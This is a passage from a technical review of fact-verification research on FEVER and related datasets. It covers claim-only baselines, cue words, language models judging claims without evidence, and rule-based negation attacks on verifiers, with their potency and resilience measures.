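| InferSent, random word vectors | claim | 54.1 |
| InferSent, GloVe word vectors | claim | 57.3 |
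| BERT | claim | 61.7 |
| Decomposable attention | claim and retrieved evidence | 52.1 |
| NSMN | claim and retrieved evidence | 69.7 |

Without any evidence, BERT scored within eight points of NSMN, the network that won the 2018 competition, and almost ten points above decomposable attention, which had evidence. BERT scored 28.4 points above chance, or 78% of NSMN's 36.4-point margin.

### Separating cue words from world knowledge

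A claim-only classifier's accuracy may come from cue words, world knowledge, or both. A person who follows cinema can judge many FEVER claims from memory, and a network trained on a lot of text might do the same. This problem is less serious in NLI datasets like SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, because general knowledge cannot settle whether the man in an unseen photo is asleep.

*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) reprints some FEVER claims that show how wording and background knowledge differ as clues to a claim's label. "Toy Story is incapable of being a film" contains one of the leading REFUTES phrases. "Tipper Gore was created in 1048" contains none of them, but anyone who knows that her husband was a recent vice president of the United States can reject it. "Woody Allen is a person" is hard to doubt even for someone who has never heard of Allen.

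Schuster and colleagues tried to separate cues from world knowledge with InferSent, a network that turns a sentence's word vectors into a single vector. They trained it once with pretrained GloVe vectors, which are computed from which words occur together in a very large body of text, and once with random vectors. GloVe places related words close together and so carries some knowledge of the world. Random vectors carry none, but they still distinguish one word from another, so the network can learn from the training claims that "did not" goes with REFUTES. Schuster and colleagues did not use BERT for this test because its pretraining text includes Wikipedia.

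With random word vectors, InferSent still scored 20.8 points above chance, and using GloVe vectors instead added only 3.2 points. From this, the paper conjectures that world knowledge is not the main reason for the claim-only scores.

The conjecture looks sound for InferSent. The 54.1% can't depend on pretraining, because there was none. The network may have learned some facts from the training claims, but the development claims come from other Wikipedia pages, so any facts that helped would mostly be generalities, such as that films have directors. The 3.2 points are harder to interpret, because GloVe probably places "failed" near "refused". That would help a network recognise rare cue words, so some of the gain may come from cues as well as facts.

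The experiment is less informative about BERT, which scored 7.6 points higher than InferSent with random vectors. That gap may come from facts BERT learned from Wikipedia, from better handling of phrases, or from both. The matching control would be to train BERT from random weights, but this would remove what it learned about English in general as well as what it learned about the world. Even if facts accounted for the whole gap, InferSent without pretraining still reached 73% of BERT's margin over chance.

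### Why one gap is eight points and another is 27

Thorne made the same comparison with RoBERTa, but gave the full verifier gold evidence. For the two-verdict version, Thorne discarded the claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO.

| Verdicts | Chance (%) | Claim only (%) | Claim and gold evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 33.3 | 61.50 | 88.93 |
| Two | 50 | 79.09 | 92.24 |

The 88.93% is typical of this model. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained RoBERTa five times on the three-verdict task and reported an average of 88.12%.

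BERT and RoBERTa have almost the same claim-only accuracy, 61.7% and 61.5%. The gap between claim-only and full models grew from 8 points to 27 because the full model improved, from 69.7% for NSMN to 88.9% for RoBERTa. NSMN is an older network, and its evidence came from a search that often failed.

Thorne's accuracies for RoBERTa and for ESIM, the network that NSMN modifies, help separate these two causes. Replacing ESIM with RoBERTa adds 7 to 10 points, and replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence adds 11 to 14, so the evidence seems to matter somewhat more than the model. This separation is only approximate because Thorne's search component was also newer than the one that supplied NSMN.

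The eight-point gap measures how much a complete 2018 system gained by searching Wikipedia. It understates how well the verifier used evidence, because even a perfect verifier gains nothing from irrelevant sentences. The 27-point gap may overstate it, because a verifier could learn to recognise the kind of sentence that Thorne supplied for NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. The two-verdict comparison, in which gold evidence reduced the error rate from 21% to 8%, avoids this problem.

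Park and colleagues found nearly the same two-verdict figure with BART, another pretrained transformer. It reached about 79% from the claim alone, 87% with evidence from a TF-IDF search, and 90% with evidence from a neural search. Better evidence raised the score further above the claim-only result, as one would expect if the model uses the evidence.

Claims written in other ways contain fewer cues for a claim-only classifier. On the claims that Park and colleagues built from Google questions, a model without evidence did only slightly better than guessing, although even the best verifier reached only 65%. Eisenschlos and colleagues designed a game to discourage claims that can be judged without evidence. One player writes claims, and another picks out the false one of a pair. The second player can earn up to 120 points but loses some for each second taken and each piece of evidence requested.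 If that player then chooses correctly, the lost points go to the writer, so an obvious claim earns its writer almost nothing. Eisenschlos and colleagues found no claims that players consistently solved without looking at the evidence. Their test used people, though, and a network can use patterns across thousands of claims that no player would notice.

### Claims that people actually made

FEVER's annotators invented their claims, but Thorne also tested RoBERTa on two datasets of claims from public life. Liar-Plus pairs statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact with text from the journalists' justifications for their ratings. MultiFC collects claims from many fact-checking websites.

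| Dataset | Claim only (%) | Claim and second text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Liar-Plus, all ratings | 28.74 | 20.48 |
| Liar-Plus, true or false | 72.59 | 70.48 |
| MultiFC | 46.02 | 44.83 |

Adding the second text lowered accuracy in all three cases. A model could in principle learn to ignore the extra text, so the drops reflect a failure of training as well as the quality of the text. An accuracy of 20.48% is not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six ratings. Thorne also points out that the second text in these datasets is not always evidence.

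Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, added a third condition, in which the model received only the evidence. They took 13,581 PolitiFact claims and 5,069 claims by the fact-checking site Snopes from MultiFC. The evidence was the top ten Google results for each claim, after removing results from the site that had checked it. The table gives BERT's macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and weights each verdict equally.

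| Claims from | Claim only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |
| PolitiFact | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

BERT rated the claims most accurately when it saw only the evidence. Hansen and colleagues had used each claim as the search query for that evidence, so the results contained clues to whether the claim was true. They do not identify these clues, but one likely source is other websites reporting that a rumour is false. A claim-only classifier could not have revealed this shortcut, because it lies entirely in the evidence.

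When Hansen and colleagues gradually removed search results from the models that used both the claim and the search results, BERT's score barely fell, while the scores of a random forest and a recurrent network fell quickly. A later study with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), reports that performance on PolitiFact and Snopes claims generally worsened as evidence was removed in both training and testing. So the evidence helps some models, but they may not be comparing it with the claim.

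Thorne argues that bias in real claims is less of a problem than bias in FEVER. The patterns in Liar-Plus and MultiFC reflect political viewpoints and fact-checkers' decisions about which claims to check, while those in FEVER reflect how annotators altered sentences. Outside FEVER, the phrase "incapable of being" does not indicate whether a claim is false.

If Thorne is right, a classifier that has learned patterns from one fact-checking site should be somewhat useful on another. Hansen and colleagues found mixed results. A claim-only BERT trained on PolitiFact scored 0.273 on Snopes claims, not far below the 0.312 of one trained on Snopes. But a classifier trained on Snopes scored 0.209 on PolitiFact claims, about what guessing among five ratings would give. Some of the bias in real claims seems to carry over, and it might help a newsroom decide what to check first. It would still be a poor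 basis for a verdict, because a true statement that resembles many false ones would be labeled false.

### What a claim-only score proves

A claim-only classifier and a full verifier are separate models. The classifier has to rely on cues in the claim because it has no other input, whereas the verifier also receives the evidence and may have learned to use the cues, the evidence, or both. A high score from the classifier therefore doesn't show that the verifier ignores the evidence, though many researchers took it as a sign of this.

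Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on NLI. Their RoBERTa model reached 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with the premise. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model classified correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field, so they moved the premise's scene to the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

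On 300 edited SNLI examples, the full model was about 73% accurate. Accuracy was 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that full models do learn to use the premise, and that partial-input baselines (classifiers that see only part of the input) are warning signs, not proof. Their evidence supports this, but the title's claim that models "don't" ignore context is too strong. Accuracy was about 18 points lower than on the unedited test set, probably in part because the model relied on the hypothesis, though the edited examples may also have been harder.

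Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used a less laborious test on ten datasets. They replaced the premise with one from another example chosen at random, which almost always makes "neutral" the correct label, and counted how often a model dropped its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Unlike Srikanth and Rudinger, they found that some models given the full input still rely on one part of it, to an extent that depends on the task and the data. GPT-3 changed its answer less often as they added solved examples to its prompt, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test rose.

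None of the ten datasets was for fact verification. An equivalent test would pair a FEVER claim with evidence about an unrelated subject, with NOT ENOUGH INFO as the correct verdict. But a verifier whose training examples for that verdict used random sentences as evidence would pass easily by detecting the change of subject, and could still rely on cue words whenever the evidence was on topic.

A low score can mislead as well. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, and chose the pairs so that only the combination gave away the label:

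| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so a single code word gives no information about the label. A model that sees both code words can look up the label without understanding either sentence.

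Feng and colleagues then looked for a milder case in the real SNLI. Their BERT model scored 70.10% from the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the model had missed. In one, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The hypothesis-only model chose entailment, and the model with the noun correctly chose contradiction. They call this an artifact because the word looks useless to a human. The noun is arguably weak evidence that the boy isn't crying, since people tend to smile at cameras, but guessing from a noun is not the inference the task was meant to test.

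When random sentences serve as the evidence for FEVER's NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, a model can identify those claims by the mismatch between claim and evidence. A classifier that sees only the claim can't detect this shortcut.

Still, the accuracies give a lower bound on the share of FEVER claims that only the full verifier judges correctly. Let G be that share, and L the share that only the claim-only classifier judges correctly. The full verifier's accuracy minus the claim-only classifier's is G − L. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses the same identity for language models that judge why an AI agent failed. For RoBERTa with three verdicts, G − L is 27.43 points, so G is at least 27.43% of the claims. On those claims, the evidence, or some artifact in it, let the full verifier succeed where the claim-only classifier failed. On the claims that both judged correctly, up to 61.5% of the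 total, the accuracies can't show whether the verifier used the evidence. Testing that requires changing the claim or the evidence while keeping the verifier fixed.

### Language models that may already know the answer

Researchers often test a large language model by putting a claim in its prompt, without training it on the dataset. Unless FEVER was in its pretraining text, the model has had no chance to learn which phrases the annotators favoured, but it may have learned the relevant fact. A high claim-only score may therefore reflect only recall of facts from pretraining, whereas for a classifier trained on FEVER it mainly suggests reliance on cue words.

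In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) had five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters label claims as supported or refuted, first from the claim alone and then with gold evidence.

| Dataset | Claim only, lowest to highest (%) | With gold evidence, lowest to highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 53 to 64 | 61 to 65 |
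| FEVEROUS | 61 to 64 | 76 to 82 |
| ClimateFEVER | 72 to 83 | 79 to 85 |

The FEVEROUS result is the easiest to interpret, because the two verdicts were equally common and the dataset's creators had monitored associations between words and verdicts. The models had probably already learned some of the facts, and providing evidence raised their scores by 14 to 20 points. The higher scores on ClimateFEVER are less impressive than they look because, judging from the published recall figures, about 72% of its claims share one verdict. Always giving that verdict would match the weakest model.

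Factors other than memory also affect these scores. Without evidence, the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled 91% of the refuted FEVEROUS claims correctly but only 34% of the supported ones. It apparently defaulted to REFUTES for unfamiliar claims. A model with this bias would do well on a test that negated only supported claims, whether or not it could handle negation.

Results are weaker on a finer scale. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked language models to place more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Without retrieval, the standard models had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. The best model reached 0.90 with summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so that score partly measures whether a model can find the right summary and copy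 the rating.

Under FEVER's definitions, a model that sees no evidence should label any ordinary factual claim NOT ENOUGH INFO, rather than SUPPORTS or REFUTES, because without evidence it cannot rule out that the claim is true or that it is false. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 to check claims from its own knowledge. It chose "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them and another verdict for the rest.

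Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, instead treat claim-only checking as a skill worth improving, because searching for evidence is slow and can return the wrong documents. They compared 18 methods on nine datasets. Several of the methods train a small classifier to label claims true or false from a language model's internal activations as it processes them. These classifiers have the same design as a claim-only classifier for FEVER, but here high accuracy is the goal.

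A classifier may have picked up knowledge or the habits of whoever wrote the claims, so Vazhentsev and colleagues focus on performance on kinds of claims that were not in the training data. Knowing where the Eiffel Tower stands should help with claims from any source, while a phrase that one group of annotators overused should help little with claims from another. Methods that used internal activations often did better than those that used only the model's output probabilities. They also note that trained classifiers often lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data, as one would expect if part of what they learn is specific to a dataset.

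## Adding and removing negation by rule: controlled tests on FEVER systems

A verifier that has learned to use evidence should reverse its verdict when "not" is correctly added to a supported or refuted claim. Thorne and Vlachos tested this in 2019 by automatically rewriting FEVER claims and running them through two baselines and the four best entries from the 2018 competition. They kept the annotated evidence for each claim, so they could work out the new verdicts without searching Wikipedia again.

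### From a common pattern to a new claim

Thorne and Vlachos first counted pairs of neighbouring words in the training claims. FEVER's annotators wrote about one property of one subject at a time, so a few constructions recur often. "Is a" occurs 14,254 times, "was born" 3,173 times and "starred in" 1,336 times.

For each common construction, they wrote a search pattern with gaps and one or more templates to put the matched words into. The pattern "X was an Y", for example, has the template "X was not an Y". Each template belongs to one of three types:

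- A meaning-preserving rewrite keeps the verdict. "X is a Y" becomes "There exists a Y called X".
- A simple negation denies the claim with little other change, and the verdict switches between SUPPORTS and REFUTES. "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which the evidence refutes, becomes "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which it supports. Some templates also add "definitely" or "certainly".
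- A complex negation denies the claim and rephrases it. "Bullitt was directed by Peter Yates", which the evidence supports, becomes "There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Peter Yates", which it refutes.

The rewrites act as a control for unusual wording. A verifier may fail on a complex negation because of the "wasn't" or because it was never trained on a claim that starts with "There is a movie called". If the wording causes the failure, the verifier should also do badly on the rewrites.

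The first study used 65 rules: 23 for rewrites, 19 for simple negations and 23 for complex ones. They matched 2,708 of the 9,999 development claims and produced 29,495 new claims, about eleven for each matched claim. Only the rewriting rules applied to claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, so the correct verdict for every negated claim was either SUPPORTS or REFUTES.

### Results by type of edit

The table gives percentage label accuracy on the matching claims before and after each type of edit. Decomposable attention and ESIM received gold evidence. The other four are complete competition systems that retrieved their own evidence. NSMN, by Nie and colleagues, came first in the competition, followed by HexaF, Athene and Papelo.

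| System | Rewrites | Simple negations | Complex negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention, gold evidence | 88.69 → 76.80 | 89.03 → 56.97 | 88.50 → 48.85 |
| ESIM, gold evidence | 88.27 → 72.11 | 88.65 → 57.93 | 86.49 → 53.91 |
| NSMN | 71.91 → 51.19 | 75.54 → 53.72 | 75.24 → 44.49 |
| HexaF | 78.24 → 56.75 | 82.17 → 56.63 | 82.36 → 49.96 |
| Athene | 68.60 → 40.32 | 71.52 → 56.95 | 71.21 → 53.00 |
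| Papelo | 74.00 → 58.61 | 68.54 → 42.87 | 69.27 → 30.02 |

The results with gold evidence are the clearest because retrieval failures cannot have caused the errors. Decomposable attention lost 12 points on rewrites, 32 on simple negations and 40 on complex ones. Unfamiliar wording therefore hurts performance by itself, but negation hurts it considerably more. ESIM's losses follow the same order, though its losses on the two kinds of negation are almost equal.

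NSMN's score dropped by similar amounts on the two tests, 20.7 points on rewrites and 21.8 on simple negations, but the tests differ in difficulty. A program that always output SUPPORTS would get half the simple negations right if the two possible verdicts were equally common, but only a third of the rewrites if all three were. NSMN's 53.72% on simple negations is barely above half, while its 51.19% on rewrites is well above a third. This comparison is approximate because Thorne and Vlachos did not publish the mix of verdicts behind these figures. Scoring only the rewrites of supported and refuted claims would have been a fairer control.

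### Athene and Papelo fell back on one verdict

Athene is the only system in the table whose score fell more on rewrites than on either kind of negation. Thorne and Vlachos inspected its output and found that it labelled most of the new claims SUPPORTS. That label is correct for every negated claim whose original was refuted, so Athene may have scored 57% and 53% on negated claims with little ability to interpret "not".

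Papelo mostly output NOT ENOUGH INFO. This verdict was sometimes correct for the rewrites, where Papelo had the smallest loss of the four competition systems, but never for the negated claims, where it had the largest. Its 30% accuracy on complex negations is far below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible verdicts.

The cause is probably how Papelo selects evidence. Its classifier compares each sentence with the claim and discards those that seem neither to support nor to refute it. If it discards the correct evidence, Papelo is likely to output NOT ENOUGH INFO. On the new claims as a whole, the share of correct evidence that it found fell from 68.72% to 48.49%, while the other systems lost about six points or less.

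Citing this study in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) write that negated test sets lowered the winning systems' accuracy by up to 29 points, but that figure is Athene's loss over all three types of edit combined. On negated claims alone, Athene lost 15 to 18 points, less than any other competition system.

### Potency and resilience

An automatic edit can cause an error by confusing the verifier or by producing a bad test claim. To take account of this, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues introduced two measures later in 2019, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. Let c be the share of an attack's claims that are valid, meaning grammatical, correctly labelled and within FEVER's guidelines. Let f(s, a) be the FEVER score of system s on the claims from attack a, and let S be the set of systems. Then:

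Potency(a) = c(a) × the average over S of [1 − f(s, a)]

Resilience(s) = Σ c(a) · f(s, a) / Σ c(a), summed over all attacks

An attack's potency is the average error rate it causes, multiplied by the share of its claims that are valid. People estimate that share by checking a sample of the attack's output. A system's resilience is its average score across attacks, with more weight on attacks that produce a larger share of valid claims.

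Thorne used these measures in the enlarged study in the 2022 thesis. Its 103 rules (41 for rewrites, 25 for simple negations and 37 for complex ones) produced about 110,000 new claims. Thorne tested five systems, the four from the competition and a pipeline of Thorne's own that used RoBERTa as its verifier.

| Edit | Average error rate (%) | Valid claims (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple negation | 42.14 | 95.7 | 40.33 |
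| Meaning-preserving rewrite | 43.15 | 91.8 | 39.61 |
| Complex negation | 44.60 | 88.5 | 39.47 |
| None (unmodified claims) | 37.04 | 91.2 | 33.78 |
| Automatic paraphrase with swapped synonyms | 57.28 | 33.3 | 19.08 |

(The thesis calls the first three rows "Negate", "Simple" and "Complex". "Simple" is almost certainly the rewrites, because Athene again does worst on it and Papelo best.)

Validity matters as well as the number of errors. Automatic paraphrasing (last row) caused the most errors in the table, but two thirds of its claims were faulty, often because it had replaced a word with a synonym for the wrong sense.

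Simple negation ranks first only because more of its claims passed the validity check, even though it caused slightly fewer errors than the rewrites. Its lead is uncertain because Thorne checked about 100 claims per attack, so each validity figure could easily be off by four or five points. Negated claims also passed the check more often than unmodified ones. Simple negation cannot repair a faulty claim, so this difference must come from chance or from the patterns selecting simpler claims.

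Potency also counts errors unrelated to the attack. Unmodified claims have a potency of 33.78% because the systems already got many of them wrong. The useful figure for simple negation is therefore its 6.55-point increase over unmodified claims, and nearly two of those points come from higher validity. Another assumption is that systems err equally often on valid and invalid claims. If most of the recorded errors fell on mislabelled claims, where the system's verdict may have been right, potency would overstate the attack's effectiveness.

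Scores from different papers are not comparable either, because potency depends on which systems are attacked. The 2019 paper included two weak baselines among the systems it attacked. Its rules had a potency of 56.53%, compared with 43.46% for unmodified claims.

The follow-up competition, in which teams wrote attacks on one another's systems, had a tougher validity check. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisers checked all the submitted claims rather than a sample. The rule-based attack, entered as a baseline, was 82.33% valid and had a potency of 49.68%. All three qualifying attacks had higher potencies, from 51.54% to 66.83%. They relied less on negation than on claims that required arithmetic, reasoning about dates or facts from several pages. Krishna and colleagues later reported 82.79% label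 accuracy on the competition's claims, helped by extra training on other claims from the competition. Because those claims mix many kinds of attack, this result doesn't show how well their system handles negation.

Resilience can favor systems that fall back on NOT ENOUGH INFO across a mixed set of attacks, because that label needs no evidence to earn a point. Papelo, for example, had the lowest original FEVER score of the five systems in the thesis, 57.36%, but the second-highest resilience, 55.52%. On negated claims alone, it had the lowest scores.

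### Two tables, two effect sizes

The thesis also compares scores before and after editing, with all rule types pooled. With gold evidence, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.92% to 67.37%, BERT's from 85.37% to 61.96% and ESIM's from 76.82% to 49.15%. The newer networks were more accurate and lost less, but RoBERTa's error rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. The thesis does not separate the rule types for these verifiers, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from negation.

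For the complete systems, this before-and-after table implies a much larger effect than the system-level scores behind potency. Averaging the FEVER scores of the four competition systems gives:

| Comparison | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after table, all rules | 67.9 | 45.6 | −22.3 |
| System-level table, average of the three rule types | 61.4 | 55.1 | −6.4 |

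The two effect sizes differ by 16 points, partly because the tables use different samples. The before-and-after table compares the development claims that matched a rule with their own rewritten versions. The system-level table uses a sample of 5,000 new claims for each type of edit, balanced by verdict. Its "unmodified" figure, an average error rate of 37.04%, appears to come from other claims, since it is exactly the rate implied by the five systems' official FEVER scores on the competition task. Claims that match common patterns are easier than average, so scores have more room to fall when the comparison starts from them. This accounts for 6.5 of the 16 points.

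The other 9.5 points come from the scores after editing, which should agree if both tables sampled the same kinds of claim. Athene scored 32.73% in the before-and-after table but between 46.33% and 56.04% on the three samples of 5,000, so no mixture of those samples could average 32.73%. A different mix of verdicts is a likely cause, because a system that outputs SUPPORTS for nearly every claim scores close to the share of supported claims, whatever the edit. The thesis doesn't give the mix for the before-and-after table, so this can't be checked.

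The before-and-after comparison is the better design for measuring the effect of editing a claim, since it keeps the source claims fixed. The first study is still more informative about how negation affects a verifier, because it separates the types of edit and supplies gold evidence.

### What each fault predicts

A drop from 89% to 57% shows that something goes wrong when "not" appears, but not what. Consider three simplified verifiers, each of which judges ordinary claims perfectly. One outputs REFUTES whenever it meets "not", as a model that had learned the cue words in FEVER might. Another ignores "not" and judges the rest of the claim. A third outputs SUPPORTS whenever the wording is unfamiliar, much as Athene seems to have done. Suppose a rule adds "not" to a claim:

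| Original verdict | Correct new verdict | Reads "not" as REFUTES | Ignores "not" | Defaults to SUPPORTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | REFUTES | right | wrong | wrong |
| REFUTES | SUPPORTS | wrong | wrong | right |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | NOT ENOUGH INFO | wrong | right | wrong |

Among supported and refuted claims, a verifier that relies on the cue word makes errors only on the refuted ones, and one that defaults to SUPPORTS makes errors only on the supported ones. Claims like those in the last row would also help, because of the three verifiers, only the one that ignores "not" gets them right, but the negation tests left them out.

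The overall figures show that these verifiers did not completely ignore the word "not". A verifier that did would give each negated claim the same verdict as its original, so it could be right about the negation only where it had been wrong about the original. Decomposable attention was wrong on 10.97% of the originals but right on 56.97% of the simple negations, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 46% of the negations. For ESIM the figure is about 47%. These figures are approximate because an original with several negated versions counts more than once in the score for negations.

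Reliance on the cue word fits the overall scores better, since a verifier that labeled every claim containing "not" as REFUTES would score 50% if the original claims were evenly split between supported and refuted. Decomposable attention scored 57% and 49% on the two kinds of negation, and ESIM scored 58% and 54%. But a verifier that handled "not" correctly half the time, regardless of the original verdict, would also score 50%, so only a breakdown by original verdict could distinguish the two. If 1,000 supported and 1,000 refuted claims were negated, the first verifier would get all of the originally supported claims right and none of the originally refuted ones, while the second would get 500 of each right.

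None of the published accounts of the rule-based attack includes this breakdown. The closest evidence is the remark about which verdicts Athene and Papelo preferred. Under the cue-word explanation, both systems should have leaned towards REFUTES, but neither did. Thorne and Vlachos suggested that the systems depended on word overlap instead. A negated claim still shares most of its words with the evidence, which could push a verifier towards SUPPORTS. This fits Athene, but not Papelo. Thorne and Vlachos released their rules and runnable copies of the systems, so someone could still produce the breakdown.

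*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) reports results by original verdict, but its "negation" inverts a number in the claim. Every claim edited this way is false, so the study does not test the case that matters most here, a false claim that becomes true when negated.

### Removing a negation

Removing a negation is less useful than it might seem. In the example from Park and colleagues, "Southpaw hasn't been released yet", the evidence refutes the claim by dating the film's release to July 2015. Without the negation, the claim becomes "Southpaw has been released", which the same evidence supports. Removing "not" from "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" has the reverse effect, changing a supported claim into a refuted one.

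| Claim with negation | Correct verdict, before → after removal | Reads "not" as REFUTES | Ignores "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southpaw hasn't been released yet | REFUTES → SUPPORTS | right → right | wrong → right |
| Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni | SUPPORTS → REFUTES | wrong → right | wrong → right |

Both verifiers judge both claims correctly once the negation is removed, so any difference between them appears only on the unedited claims. Accuracy would rise for both after removal, and a study that reported only the accuracy after removal would reveal no fault in either verifier.

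If accuracy falls instead, the verifier may be using a different shortcut. It might treat the absence of negative words as a sign of SUPPORTS, which would give the wrong verdict for "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". Testing this requires negated claims that the evidence supports, and FEVER has few of them.

None of the 103 rules printed in Thorne's thesis removes a negation. Most of the patterns could not match a negated claim, because a pattern containing "is a" does not match "is not a". Lee and colleagues both added and removed negations. In 172 claims about COVID-19, they replaced auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "can" with their negated forms, or did the reverse if the claim was already negative. Their test set contained both versions of each claim, with opposite verdicts, so a model that ignored negation would get exactly one of each pair right, for an accuracy of 50%.

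Their method uses GPT-2, an early language model, without training it on labelled claims. GPT-2 measures how improbable the claim is as a continuation of the evidence (its perplexity), and the claim counts as supported if its perplexity is below a threshold. With the threshold set from two labelled examples, accuracy was 66.75% on the original claims and 52.98% on the pairs. If accuracy on the original half of the pairs stayed at about 67%, it was only about 39% on the edited half. That is close to the score of a model whose verdicts were unaffected by "not", although negating a claim did change GPT-2's perplexity, by 122 on average. Cue words from FEVER cannot explain this result, because the method did not use FEVER's training claims for this test.

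A RoBERTa model trained on two examples did worse, scoring 52.66% on the original claims and 46.75% on the pairs. It had hardly learned the task, so its result is weak evidence about negation.

Some of the labels in this test are also doubtful. Lee and colleagues used only two verdicts and labelled a claim "Unsupported" if it was refuted or if current research could not settle it. After negation, both kinds became "Supported". But research that has not settled whether a treatment works does not support the claim that the treatment doesn't work. They did not report results by original verdict or by direction of edit.

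### Faulty rules, odd sentences and failed searches

Similar labelling problems affect some of the FEVER rules. One complex negation turns a claim about a film's director into a statement that the person "was not involved in the production" of the film. When the rule is applied to the refuted claim "Bullitt was directed by Phillip D'Antoni", it labels the new claim SUPPORTS. But the evidence names D'Antoni as the film's producer, so the correct verdict is still REFUTES, and a verifier that returned it would be marked wrong.

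A rule can also negate the wrong part of a claim. *FactKG* (2023), which describes a dataset of claims checked against a knowledge graph, notes that adding a negation to a refuted claim makes it supported only if the negation falls on the false part. Thorne's rule for "an American" replaces the nationality with "that originated from outside the United States". If a claim calls an American film "an American novel", the false part is "novel". The rule leaves that error in place and makes the origin false too, yet it changes the verdict to SUPPORTS.

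Other rules produce sentences that hardly anyone would write. "Was born in Paris" becomes "was not born on Paris", because the template uses "on" for both dates and places. The templates that deny a birthplace don't check whether the claim mentions a place, so a claim about a birth year can become "There exists a place, 1962, that was not the birthplace of the person …". Even a harmless pattern can produce an awkward sentence, as when "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" became "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". Several other templates in the thesis appear with the subject and description in the wrong order, but this is probably a printing error, since most of the generated claims passed the validity check.

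Thorne and Vlachos inspected 300 claims for their first study and found 30 that were ungrammatical or nonsensical, 21 of which used "it" for a person. They checked only grammar and sense, so they could have missed well-formed claims with the wrong verdict. In their complete check for the 2019 competition, the organisers assessed both grammar and verdicts and rejected almost 18% of the rule-based claims. On the pessimistic assumption that the first study's negated claims were equally faulty and every fault counted as an error, bad claims could explain about 18 of the 32 points that decomposable attention lost on simple negations, and the other 14 would still be a real failure. In the thesis, only 4.3% of the checked simple negations were invalid, so faulty claims could explain very little.

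Unnatural wording is a separate problem, because a sentence can be correct and still unlike anything in the training data. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes the negations that FEVER's annotators wrote as trivial additions of "not". The annotators also used phrases such as "failed to", but few FEVER claims are worded like "There does not exist a …". Failure on the complex templates is therefore weak evidence about how verifiers handle negation in ordinary sentences. Results on the simple negations are better evidence, since most of these negations closely resemble claims that annotators wrote.

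In complete systems, search errors can also make the effect of negation look larger or smaller. Papelo's search failed more often on the edited claims, which added to its losses. In the 2018 baseline, poor search made the loss look smaller. Decomposable attention lost 32 points on simple negations with gold evidence but only 15 with the evidence the baseline retrieved, because bad evidence had already made many of its verdicts on the original claims wrong. The potency figures in the thesis all come from complete systems, so they do not isolate the effect on the verifier.

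The large number of test claims also makes the results look more precise than they are. The 29,495 new claims in the first study came from 2,708 originals and 65 rules, so one badly understood claim or one awkward template could produce many errors. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), which separates search errors from errors of judgement, accounts for this by grouping variants of the same claim into families and resampling whole families to estimate uncertainty. Its 93 claims from the FEVER 2.0 competition form 68 families. Thorne and Vlachos reported no margins of error. A correction of this kind would probably not erase their effects with gold evidence, which are large, but it might erase the one-point differences between types of edit in the thesis.

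## Swapping antonyms and inserting cue words

Adding "not" to a claim changes both its meaning and its cue words. Swapping in an antonym reverses the meaning without adding "not", and inserting a negative phrase that asserts nothing new adds a cue word without changing the meaning.

The table again uses the invented claim "Marta Lind won the 1998 election", with evidence that Lind won with 54% of the vote. It compares the correct verdicts with those of two simplified verifiers. The first relies entirely on cue words, outputting REFUTES if the claim contains "not" and SUPPORTS otherwise. The second uses the evidence properly but outputs NOT ENOUGH INFO when the wording is strange.

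| Claim | Correct verdict | Relies on cue words | Fails on strange wording |
|---|---|---|---|
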